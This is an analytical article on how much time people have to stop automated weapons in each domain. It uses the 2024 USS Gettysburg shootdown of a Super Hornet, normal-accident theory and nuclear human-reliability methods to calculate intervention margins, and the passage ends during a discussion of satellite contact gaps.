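# How Much Time People Have to Intervene in Automated Warfare: Comparing Sea, Air, Land, Space and Cyber by Delay, Tempo and Time to Effect

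## What an intervention window is

An intervention window is the time during which people can still stop an automated weapon or defence system from doing irreversible harm. It opens when a person could first observe a sign of a problem and closes at the point of no return, the last moment when an order can still prevent the harm. Windows range from seconds for a short-range missile to days for some undersea vehicles, but even a long window is useless if people cannot get an order to the weapon.

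The idea of an intervention window draws on safety research on nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works, where a failure can spread faster than operators can diagnose it. Weapons are a harder case because an enemy may be trying to make them fail. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (2025) describes high-stakes systems as those where errors have severe consequences, uncertainty or time pressure is high, and overseers have little chance to reverse a mistake. An automated weapon can easily meet all three conditions.

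### A shootdown in the Red Sea

Late on 21 December 2024 (UTC), jets from the US aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman were returning from a night of fighting the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which ran the carrier group's air defence, fired two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles at two of them. The first destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the episode from the Navy's 152-page investigation.

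Gettysburg uses Aegis, an automated system that builds a picture of the surrounding air and sea and controls the ship's weapons. That night the picture was wrong. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's Identification Friend or Foe equipment was malfunctioning and that the sailors on watch did not know it. This equipment sends a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The watch had just changed, and a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. The jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The captain then decided to fire.

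So a person gave the order, relying on a picture that machines had largely put together. How far the machines were at fault is debatable. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and weak cohesion across the group, but not equipment. Yet a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, which suggests that equipment may also have contributed.

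The window opened at different moments for different people. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its findings. By his account, at least one operator on Gettysburg had already received a valid "friend" reply from the jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter, and when the jet reappeared on the screens, someone labelled it an incoming missile. On the carrier, the first sign of the mistake came only at 11:25, when the group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The crew of the first jet watched the launch and assumed the ship was aiming at a drone, until the missile turned towards them.

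Neither Air Force Times nor TWZ gives the missile's flight time or the last moment the ship could have aborted it. For illustration only, the table uses an assumed flight time of 30 seconds and an assumed abort cutoff of 5 seconds before impact.

| Mark on the timeline | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First visible sign on the cruiser: a "friend" reply | Before firing, exact time unknown | Station HYPO |
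| First visible sign on the carrier: friendly markings | 11:25 p.m. | Air Force Times |
| Firing of the first missile | 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Air Force Times |
| Last moment of recall (point of no return) | 25 seconds after firing | Assumed |
| Impact | 30 seconds after firing | Assumed |

If the lawyer saw the markings just as the missile left the ship, the carrier's staff had a window of 25 seconds. Against that stands the time required, meaning the time that people and their links need to notice, understand, decide, send an order and have it carried out. The investigation found that the battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the group, gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. That is more than ten times the assumed window. (The difference between time available and time required is the margin, and a negative margin means that intervention comes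 too late.)

The crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode before they saw the second one launch, and both launches happened between 11:25 and 11:26. The first missile must therefore have flown for less than two minutes, so five minutes is too long even if the guess of 30 seconds is wrong.

Each shot has its own intervention window, so an order that came too late for the first jet could still have spared the second. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Fox News reported days later that the Navy was examining whether the ship had switched off that missile's guidance, and The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact". It remains unclear whether a sailor switched it off. If one did, that recall succeeded within a minute or so of another that failed. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but never fired on it.

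Misdirected fire is still a problem. Phillips (2026) reports in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* that "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft brought down an F-16 over the Middle East in early December 2026. The pilot ejected.

### Tight coupling and the clock

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw and then spread before anyone can contain them. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* presents the theory as a chart with two axes.

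One axis runs from linear to complex interactions. On an assembly line, a failure affects the next step and is easy to see. In a chemical plant, the parts share connections and feed back on one another, and operators have to infer the state of the process from indirect readings. The other axis runs from loose to tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that little slack remains to stop a failure from spreading. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. The university can find a substitute for an absent teacher and retract a mistaken decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow placed military early warning in the same category.

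Most of the traits on this chart are hard to measure, but delay can be timed. Interactive complexity has no unit, and whether a task allows "only one method" is a matter of judgement. Tightly coupled processes cannot wait, and for any process we can record how long it waits before the next step becomes unavoidable. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US government site about patient safety, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has started.

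People need more time to intervene in a complex system, and tight coupling leaves them less time to do it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives timings for the Three Mile Island accident. The opening cascade of failures and automatic safety responses took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure-release valve had stuck open.

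Perrow concluded that societies should abandon or radically redesign the worst of these systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic. In their reading, the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity and can cause accidents of its own. Designers can also loosen the coupling between a system's parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far apart so that they have time to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. *Accidents, Normal* also describes air traffic control as a system that separation rules helped to loosen. Both sides agree on how slack prevents accidents, though they disagree about whether accidents are inevitable. It follows that an intervention window is partly a design choice, and that commanders can use it up. Dulac and colleagues note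 that a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft with few consequences, but that in war speed competes with safety. The Truman group, for example, was landing jets under drone and missile attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe human control by the person's position relative to the machine's "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, it continues unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the system and correct it in time.

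The last two words of that definition are important. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake. The controls are a real safeguard at low speed with an attentive driver, but "merely the illusion of control" in dense traffic at highway speed with a driver who is not paying attention. A person whose margin is negative is out of the loop, regardless of the term used in the manual.

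In the Gettysburg case, people held two of these positions. The captain was in the loop, since the ship fired on his decision. The admiral's staff on the carrier were on the loop, under what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own authority while the senior commander watches and can overrule them. Eyer asks why nobody overruled the captain. The time that passed without an order suggests that the staff could not understand the situation before it was over. Requiring the captain's approval before firing did not help either, because he was looking at the same faulty picture. An operator likewise approved the first of the Patriot missile system's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

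Scharre argues for keeping a person there because the person can limit the damage even when unable to prevent the failure. He defines damage potential as the amount of damage a malfunctioning system could do before a human operator can take corrective action. It depends on the system's inherent hazard and the time from failure to corrective action. Inherent hazard comes from the task and the surroundings; a weapon with 2,000-pound bombs, for example, is more hazardous than one with a taser. For weapons, he adds the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition on board and the geographic reach, which affect how much harm the weapon can do in that time.

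Scharre tests the idea on four weapons that attack radars, supposing that each has the same faulty targeting software. HARM, a US missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit one wrong target. Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over a wide area until it finds a radar and dives into it, can also hit only one, but it can search for more than two and a half hours. A hypothetical drone that needs its controller's approval before each shot might make one error before the controller stops approving. Without that step, the same drone could go on attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. A fault in shared software would also affect every weapon of the type at once, so Scharre wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all the weapons in operation.

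Scharre counts from the failure itself, whereas the intervention window opens only when there is something for a person to see. On Gettysburg, the identification equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. A commander can count from the failure to estimate how much harm might build up unnoticed, or from the first visible sign to judge whether anyone could have stopped a particular shot. The second question is narrower and easier to put numbers on.

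### Six domains and five measures

A domain is a setting in which forces operate. Undersea forces work below the surface, where water blocks most radio signals. Sea-surface forces are ships and boats. The air domain covers aircraft, drones and missiles. Land forces fight on the ground, often among buildings and civilians. The space domain covers satellites and the weapons that people might use against them. Cyberspace consists of computer networks and the software that runs on them. Many operations involve more than one domain. For example, the Gettysburg shootdown began on a ship and ended in the air.

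Five measures describe how much time people have to intervene in each domain. Link delay is the time a message takes to arrive, including any wait for a connection. Human decision time is how long people take to notice a problem, understand it and choose what to do. Tempo is the rate at which a system, or an exchange between systems, produces new actions. Time to effect is the time between launching or triggering an attack and its effect on the target. Reversibility is how fully and how quickly people can restore what an attack disabled.

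Link delay and human decision time add to the time needed to intervene. Time to effect usually sets most of the time available after launch, and tempo determines how many further actions occur while people are still considering the first. Reversibility can move the point of no return. If a victim can fully restore a disabled network, the window stays open after the attack.

Time to effect is not enough on its own to rank the domains. Harpy stays in the air more than thirty times as long as HARM, so it looks far safer by that measure. But Scharre warns that operators may be unable to recall a Harpy once it is flying. In that case the extra hours give nobody a chance to intervene, and they give the munition longer to find the wrong radar.

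Suppose a missile flies for 60 seconds and accepts an abort command until 5 seconds before impact. If its crew spots an error at launch and needs 40 seconds to get the command through, they have 15 seconds to spare. Now suppose an undersea weapon takes six hours to reach its target and cannot receive messages on the way. Its point of no return is launch, even though it takes 360 times as long as the missile to arrive.

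A ranking by link delay fails just as easily. The warning about Gettysburg's missiles reached the strike group by voice radio with almost no delay, but the order to stop did not come for nearly five minutes.

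## Calculating the window from time available and time required

No single measure ranks the domains correctly, so an analyst has to combine them. The simplest way is to add up the steps that make up the time required and subtract the total from the time available:

time required = sensing + report link + understanding + decision + authorisation + order link + execution

margin = time available − time required

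### Adding up the steps

The analyst works backwards from the harm, first naming the irreversible effect, such as a missile hitting an aircraft, and finding its point of no return. The analyst then identifies the earliest sign that a person could have seen, lists the steps between that sign and the point of no return, and assigns a time to each. The table does this for an imaginary missile crew, and every figure in it is an assumption.

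| Step | What happens | Seconds (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | An operator notices the sign | 3 |
| Report link | The report reaches the officer in charge | 1 |
| Understanding | The officer works out what is wrong | 10 |
| Decision | The officer chooses to abort | 5 |
| Authorisation | A superior approves | 6 |
| Order link | The order reaches the missile | 1 |
| Execution | The missile turns away or disarms | 4 |
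| Total time required | | 30 |

If the sign appears 60 seconds before the point of no return, the margin is 30 seconds.

The time required is easy to miscalculate. Execution lasts until the weapon is harmless, which may be well after someone presses the abort button. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its analysts the same warning about reactors. If operators must cool a reactor below a certain temperature, the time required includes the cooling, which typically takes much longer than starting it. Steps can also repeat or overlap. An officer who asks for a second report waits for the report link twice. When two people work at the same time, their steps together take only as long as the slower person needs.

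### Where the clock starts

Suppose a radar fault occurs 100 seconds before the imaginary crew's point of no return. The first visible sign appears 40 seconds later, and an alarm sounds 35 seconds after that.

| Clock starts at | Time available | Time required | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault | 100 s | 30 s | +70 s |
| The first observable sign | 60 s | 30 s | +30 s |
| The alarm | 25 s | 30 s | −5 s |

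The first row is wrong because nobody can respond to a fault before it shows. The other two rows can both be right. A crew watching its displays closely may catch the first sign, while a crew with other work will probably react only to the alarm. The alarm might save that crew the three seconds of sensing, but the crew would still be two seconds late.

Engineers who design refineries and chemical plants have the same difficulty with what they call process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from a British association of equipment users, takes its definition from the international standard IEC 61508. It counts from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. In Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, two engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler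 quote a nearly identical definition from a related standard, IEC 61511. Their own formula, however, starts at the alarm:

process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

The difference can be large. Akintoye and Harrow applied their method to part of a plant that makes para-xylene, an industrial chemical. Their values can be used to calculate how much of the time, counted from the fault, has gone when the alarm sounds. The last column simplifies by assuming a steady rate of change. Real rates vary, so the engineers ran a dynamic simulation.

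| Hazard | Normal value | Alarm | Limit | Share of time gone at the alarm (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor outlet too hot | 62 °C | 80 °C | 120 °C | 31% |
| Column pressure too high | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar | 6% |
| Liquid level too low | 33% | 20% | 5% | 46% |

Counting from the fault nearly doubles the apparent window for the liquid level, but the choice of definition makes little difference for the pressure hazard.

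Akintoye and Harrow describe a case in which the alarm never reached the operator. At the British oil depot at Buncefield, a level sensor failed, so the high-level alarm didn't go off. An independent switch that should have shut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. The operator had plenty of time if the window is counted from the sensor's failure, but none if it is counted from the alarm.

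### How long a plant operator must have

Safety engineers require more than a positive margin before they count a person's response as a safeguard. Akintoye and Harrow cite industry guidance that recommends giving an operator a minimum of about 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm, which includes detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. All three hazards in the table left much less time than this, so the engineers concluded that an alarm could not serve as an independent layer of protection against any of them.

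Even when an operator has enough time to respond, safety guidance limits the risk reduction a company can claim for that response. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, divides alarms that depend on a human response into two classes. A company may claim that an alarm in the lower class reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10. To claim more, it must treat the alarm and the operator as a full safety system and meet a stricter standard. This caution may reflect how often operators fail. A separate HSE table gives a typical failure rate for operator action of one in 10 demands, and one in 100 at best.

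Gettysburg's first missile flew for less than two minutes, so under the 20-minute rule the ship's crew could not have counted as a safeguard after launch. A 20-minute minimum may be too strict for weapons crews, who train to act in seconds, but the engineers' method would also suit military designers. The engineers set the minimum first, then checked each hazard against it and stopped relying on the operator for any hazard that failed. A navy could likewise require automatic safeguards, or tighter limits on firing, wherever a weapon leaves its crew less than the minimum time.

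### Being late and being wrong

A person can have enough time and still do the wrong thing. The NRC's staff developed a method that separates running out of time from making a mistake when estimating how likely a reactor crew is to fail at a given action in an emergency. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) sets out the first version, and the NRC issued a revision in 2022.

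In this method, the analyst measures time from the start of the event, for example when the reactor shuts down, and estimates how long it will be before the action no longer helps. Subtracting the delay before operators receive and acknowledge the cue to act gives the time available. The time required is the time to think plus the time to carry out the action, including any coordination between teams. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* calculates a time margin for plant fires from the same quantities.

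The NRC's method differs slightly from the sum above. If a crew overlooks a visible sign for 20 seconds, an NRC analyst subtracts 20 seconds from the time available. The sum above instead includes those 20 seconds in sensing, which increases the time required. Both methods give the same margin, as long as the analyst counts the delay only once.

The analyst then estimates two probabilities. P_t is the chance that a crew working at a normal pace needs more time than it has. P_c is the chance that the crew fails despite having enough time. Operators may miss the cue, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out the action wrongly, and separate teams may fail to coordinate. The NRC bases P_c on how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is, then adjusts for 17 other factors, such as noise, fatigue and staffing. The decision to fire on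 the Super Hornet arguably falls mostly under P_c, because the captain had a false picture of the situation.

An action succeeds only if the crew is neither late nor wrong, so the overall chance of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

The NRC lets analysts assume that a crew will catch its own mistake only if four conditions are met. The crew must be able to go back and correct the failed step, a cue must reveal the mistake, someone must be assigned to watch for that cue, and the cue must come early enough to leave time for the correction. All four would make sense for a weapon, and only the last is about time. A long-flying missile that nobody is assigned to watch would fail the third condition, however much spare time there was to intervene.

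### When both times vary

A 30-second margin calculated from typical times may disappear when a crew is slow or a threat arrives fast. Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues (2024) warn in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that single estimates can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and conditions. A better calculation treats each time as a range of possible values, some more likely than others, and estimates how often the time required exceeds the time available.

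The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required. In a lognormal, the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, so most crews finish near the median time and a few take far longer. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared four kinds of distribution with recorded completion times for reactor operators, and the lognormal fitted best. The NRC has less evidence about the time available, and suggests starting with a lognormal there too and then trying other shapes.

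Two numbers define a lognormal distribution: the median and the log spread, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time. If both times are lognormal and independent of each other, the chance of being too late is

P_t = 1 − Φ( ln(A ÷ R) ÷ √(a² + r²) )

Here A and R are the median times available and required, a and r are the spreads of the logarithms of those times, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

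The imaginary missile crew has a median of 60 seconds available and a median of 30 seconds required. If the log spreads are 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, the combined spread is 0.72. The natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 30 is 0.69, and dividing it by the combined spread gives 0.96. About 17% of a bell curve lies above that value, so the crew would be too late about one time in six, despite a 30-second margin between the medians.

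Now suppose the navy lets the officer abort without a superior's approval, which saves six seconds, and improves the display so that understanding and deciding take six seconds instead of 15. The median time required falls to 15 seconds, and the chance of being late falls to about 3%.

The next table adds an assumed 10% chance of a wrong judgement, in line with HSE's typical figure for operators. All the inputs are illustrative.

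| Median available | Median required | Chance of being too late | Overall chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 30 s | 17% | 25% |
| 60 s | 15 s | 3% | 12% |
| 160 s | 30 s | 1% | 11% |

With these spreads, the risk of lateness falls to 1% only when the time available is more than five times the time required. As the last column shows, extra time reduces the overall risk very little once lateness is rare, because that risk cannot fall below the 10% chance of a wrong judgement. A faster procedure could also make judgement worse. If dropping the superior's approval doubled the chance of a wrong judgement to 20%, the overall risk in the second row would be 22%, and most of the benefit would be lost.

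The formula for overall failure assumes that being late and being wrong are independent, which is doubtful. The NRC counts time pressure as a cause of wrong judgement, so a short window should raise both risks. The time available and the time required may also be linked, because a fast attack leaves less time and is probably harder to understand. If the logarithms of the two times had a correlation of −0.5, the 17% would become 21%.

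In *Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis*, Suh, Kim and Park (2021) made this comparison for a loss of cooling in a Korean reactor design, with failure of the reactor vessel as the point of no return. They estimated the time available from computer simulations of the accident. For the time required, they added the times needed to diagnose the problem and decide, carry out the plan, check that it had worked, and bring in and install portable pumps. Part of their data came from tabletop exercises, and they assumed emergency teams would need about two hours to reach the site and be ready. Since no exact formula exists for the sum of several lognormal times, they drew a random value for each step, added the values, and repeated this many times. An analyst with figures for each of the seven steps in a weapon's chain of command could do the same.

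### Harm that builds up until someone stops it

So far there has been one missile and one moment after which an order is useless. Many automated systems do harm bit by bit. For these the useful question is how much damage occurs before people regain control:

harm = harm rate × time required

If a cyber defence tool wrongly disconnects two computers every second, and people need 30 seconds from the first sign of a problem to stop it, they lose 60 computers. If the tool had already been doing this for 40 seconds before anyone could see a problem, they lose another 80. Scharre's damage potential counts from the failure itself, so it would include all 140.

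The median response time understates the average loss, because slow responses add more losses than fast ones prevent. With the log spread of 0.6 used above, a median of 30 seconds corresponds to an average of about 36 seconds, and so to an average of about 72 computers lost after the first sign. One response in 20 would take 80 seconds or more, and at least 160 computers would be lost.

Ammunition can limit the damage. If a launcher with eight missiles fires one every five seconds, it will have fired six by the time an order to stop firing takes effect 30 seconds later. All eight are gone after 35 seconds, so further delay doesn't change the number fired. In other cases, the rate of damage increases over time. If malicious software doubles the number of infected computers every 10 seconds, one infection becomes eight in 30 seconds but 64 in 60.

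When harm accumulates over time, an analyst can still calculate a margin by choosing a tolerable loss. If computers are being lost at two a second and a commander can accept losing 20, the time available is 10 seconds. A crew that needs 30 seconds has a margin of −20 seconds. The limit of 20 computers is the commander's judgement about acceptable damage and cannot be calculated.

### How far to trust the numbers

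A limited search found no published calculation of this kind for a weapon, although militaries may have made them in secret. In *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, McFarland (2022) considers how much capacity to intervene the law of war requires an attacker to keep, and calls quantifying that capacity "a more difficult challenge" than describing it. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but states tolerate missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines that lie unsupervised for long periods.

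The NRC thinks its method could work outside the nuclear industry, but it would be harder to apply to weapons. Reactor operators rehearse written procedures in simulators, and their recorded times vary little. The NRC uses a log spread of 0.28 for control-room crews, which means the slowest one in 20 take at least about 1.6 times the median. It warns that 0.28 may be too low even for plant staff working outside the control room. Combat crews face less familiar situations, so their times would vary more, but the 0.6 used in the missile example is only a guess at the spread. Militaries often keep the real timings secret, especially a missile's last abort point.

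An adversary also breaks an assumption behind the whole calculation. A reactor does not pick the worst moment to fail, but an attacker can. With the figures used above, the shortest 5% of windows last 31 seconds or less. If an enemy could always arrange a 31-second window, the imaginary crew would be late almost half the time instead of one time in six. For a deliberate attack, then, the shortest plausible window is a better input than the typical one. (For accidents such as the Gettysburg shootdown, where nobody was trying to create the mistake, the typical range is easier to defend.)

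Sceptics may object that the arithmetic makes guesses look more precise than they are, and the nuclear industry's experience supports them. In an example from the NRC, operators have a median of 30 minutes for a task that takes a median of 20. The chance of being late is 0.29% if the time available follows a lognormal distribution and 2.5% if it follows a Weibull distribution, another common choice in reliability work. If the analyst treats the time available as exactly 30 minutes, the chance is 0.013%. The highest figure is almost 200 times the lowest, although the medians are the same in all three cases. The NRC has also acknowledged that the many methods of estimating human error make different assumptions and often give different results. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, add that many older methods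 lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulators' decisions.

This is a good reason to distrust any single percentage, including the 17% above, which would be 8% if the imaginary crew's variability matched that of reactor operators. A plain margin such as "thirty seconds to spare" is more misleading than a percentage, because it depends on the same guesses and also leaves out slow crews and fast threats.

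It is better to enter the times as ranges and report the window as a range. Where records are missing, analysts can question people who have watched many crews at work. The 2020 version of the NRC's method suggests asking how long the slowest five crews in 100 would take, how long the fastest five would take, and by when half would have finished. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop of this kind with six specialists that lasted two and a half hours. The workshop covered how to estimate the time available and the time required. It produced no figures, but it suggests that a structured process need not take much time or many people.

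If experts can only place a missile crew's median time required between 20 and 45 seconds, then with 60 seconds available and the same spreads as before, the crew's chance of being late is between 6% and 35%. That range is too wide to certify a weapon as safe, but a commander can learn from it that a positive margin doesn't guarantee the crew will act in time. Other cases are clear despite poor data. For example, no plausible distribution would have given the carrier's staff a positive margin for the first Gettysburg missile.

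## Communication delay, bandwidth and gaps in contact

To stop a machine from a distance, people need two messages to get through: a report that reaches someone able to judge it, and an order that reaches the machine. Each message has a link delay with four parts:

link delay = distance ÷ signal speed + message size ÷ data rate + processing and queueing + wait for the next contact

Travel time is distance divided by signal speed, which is about 1.5 km per second for sound in seawater and about 300,000 km per second for radio in air or space. Sending time is message size divided by the link's data rate. Processing and queueing time includes encryption, compression, relaying and waiting behind earlier messages. The wait for the next contact is zero while the link is working, but it can be minutes or hours when the link is down, and then the other delays hardly matter.

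### Under the sea

Ordinary radio signals penetrate seawater by only a few centimetres (*Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity*, 2026), so underwater vehicles mostly communicate by sound. In *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN*, Xu, Lou and Alouini (2026) put the range of acoustic links at tens of kilometres and their typical data rate at 1 to 10 kilobits per second (kbit/s). Sound takes 6.7 seconds to travel 10 km and would take 67 seconds to travel 100 km, which is probably too far for a single link.

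Orders are short. A 200-character order is 1,600 bits and takes 0.16 seconds to send at 10 kbit/s, so over 10 km nearly all of its delay is travel time. Reports can be much longer, especially if they include images. A one-megabyte image is eight million bits and takes about 13 minutes to send at the same rate, or more than two hours at 1 kbit/s. If a person has to see an image before deciding, the report takes far more of the time available to intervene than the order does.

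Commercial acoustic modems reach 62.5 kbit/s, according to *Above and Below* (2026), which would cut the time to send the image to about two minutes. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) reports that optical links can exceed a gigabit per second across 100 metres in good conditions. At one gigabit per second, the image would take eight milliseconds to send, but the supervisor's vessel or relay would have to stay within 100 metres of the vehicle.

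The usual remedy is to send less data. Xu and colleagues propose that seabed sensors analyse their own readings and send only a short notice of an event. *Above and Below* describes a way of compressing sonar data so that cooperating robots need an average of only 0.95 to 3.38 kbit/s, depending on the site. A short notice arrives in seconds, which makes a late response less likely, but the person who reads it has to trust the machine's interpretation of its sensor data, as the crew of Gettysburg did. A commander who receives only the words "hostile submarine" has little chance of catching an error and is therefore more likely to make a wrong decision.

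Some messages also never arrive. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of three vehicles off the Italian coast in water about 100 metres deep. When the vehicles were about 1 km apart, moving them to a better depth measurably increased the share of messages that arrived. At shorter distances, depth made little difference.

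A sender using an underwater acoustic link must wait for a reply to know whether an order arrived. Li, López-Benítez and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed delayed-information projection for underwater navigation under acoustic measurement latency*, give the round-trip time as twice the distance divided by the speed of sound, excluding processing time. Over 10 km, that is 13.3 seconds. If half of all messages fail to arrive and the sender repeats the order every 13.3 seconds until a reply comes, the order takes 20 seconds to arrive on average, and one order in eight takes more than 46 seconds.

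If the supervisor is on land, a device at or near the surface must also convert the acoustic signal to radio or light. *CHAIN* notes that researchers have hardly studied the delay and reliability of such routes in real sea conditions. The radio part adds little travel time. Even through a distant satellite, it would take about a quarter of a second, whereas sound takes 6.7 seconds to travel through 10 km of water.

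### Broadcasts to submarines

Radio signals can reach a submerged submarine if their frequency is low enough. Navies use very low frequency (VLF) signals, between 3 and 30 kilohertz, whose waves are 10 to 100 km long. These signals carry little data. Gast (2019), in *Evolution of VLF and LF Systems*, explains that any practical antenna is tiny compared with the wave, so engineers have to tune it sharply to radiate enough power. The antenna then passes only a narrow band of frequencies, typically 50 to 500 hertz wide, which limits the data rate. Gast, who works for a manufacturer of naval radios, gives a typical rate of 200 bits per second and argues that newer transmitters could exceed it.

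The Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)* describes the US submarine broadcast of the 1990s, which had up to four channels of 50 bits per second each. A 200-character message takes 32 seconds to send on one such channel and less than a fiftieth of a second to travel 5,000 km, so sending time is almost the whole delay unless the message has to queue. The broadcast was a continuous sequence of prioritised messages that normally lasted two hours. An urgent order would presumably go first, but a routine correction might wait a long time. Extremely low frequencies, below VLF, are slower still, at a few bits per minute.

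The broadcast also runs only from shore to submarine, so the sender gets no acknowledgement. An officer who transmits "cancel the attack" cannot tell whether the submarine received it, and can only repeat the message. If each transmission has a 90% chance of reception (an assumed figure) and failures are independent, three transmissions take 96 seconds and give a 99.9% chance that at least one is received, but the officer still cannot confirm that the order arrived.

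A submarine can answer by satellite, but it has to raise an antenna mast above the water. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shipboard Communications Equipment*, a description of US Navy equipment from the mid-1990s, warns that an enemy can detect the mast, which makes the submarine less stealthy. US submarines of that period also carried expendable satellite buoys.

The crew of a submarine can notice a mistake and stop an attack themselves, but an uncrewed underwater vehicle has no one on board to do so. Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, conclude that submerged vehicles must plan and make decisions on board, without relying on an operator in real time.

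### Satellites and remotely piloted aircraft

Pilots of large military drones often sit thousands of kilometres away and control them by satellite. A geostationary satellite stays over the same spot on the equator at an altitude of about 35,800 km, so a radio signal travels at least 71,600 km up and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds. The drone's video and the pilot's command each make this trip, so nearly half a second passes before the drone can respond to what its camera shows. A satellite 550 km up, a common height for the Starlink network, cuts the travel time to about four milliseconds each way.

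Real delays are longer. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) cites a 2005 report that gives one-way delays of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for remotely piloted aircraft beyond the horizon. The lower figure is close to the physical minimum for a signal relayed by a geostationary satellite. At the upper figure, about three quarters of the delay must come from sources other than the satellite path, such as processing, encryption and ground networks.

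Newer measurements exist for low-orbit satellites, though they come from small civilian drones. *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (2026) compared Starlink with a mobile phone network on flights in September and December 2025. With Starlink, 95% of round trips took less than 50 milliseconds, while the phone network was roughly three times slower. The computed round trip via a satellite 550 km up is only about seven milliseconds, so most of a 50-millisecond delay comes from processing, queueing and the network on the ground. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) also found that round trips often took less than 50 milliseconds, but the connection frequently switched satellites and occasionally failed when the drone flew fast.

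Delays this short greatly affect someone steering an aircraft. Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel, had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with varying delays between their controls and the aircraft. He scored their positions from 1 (directly behind the opponent) to −1 (directly in front). In fights that began at high speed, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the average score by 0.406, and he estimates that a drop of this size would probably make a pilot lose an evenly matched fight. With delays of 0.75 seconds or more, the pilots also had trouble controlling their speed.

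If a supervisor who only has to veto an attack needs 30 seconds to notice, understand and decide, a one-second communication delay lengthens the time required by about 3%. Replacing a geostationary link with a low-orbit one would therefore help a pilot much more than it would help the hypothetical missile crew.

### When the satellite is out of sight

A single low-orbit satellite is often out of reach. Xu and colleagues give an orbital period of 90 to 120 minutes, and a satellite stays visible from any one place for only 5 to 10 minutes per pass. Suppose it circles the Earth every 90 minutes and passes over its only ground station for 10 minutes each time. Controllers then have no contact for the other 80. If a problem arises at a random moment, the chance of being in a gap is 80 ÷ 90 and the average wait within a gap is 40 minutes, so

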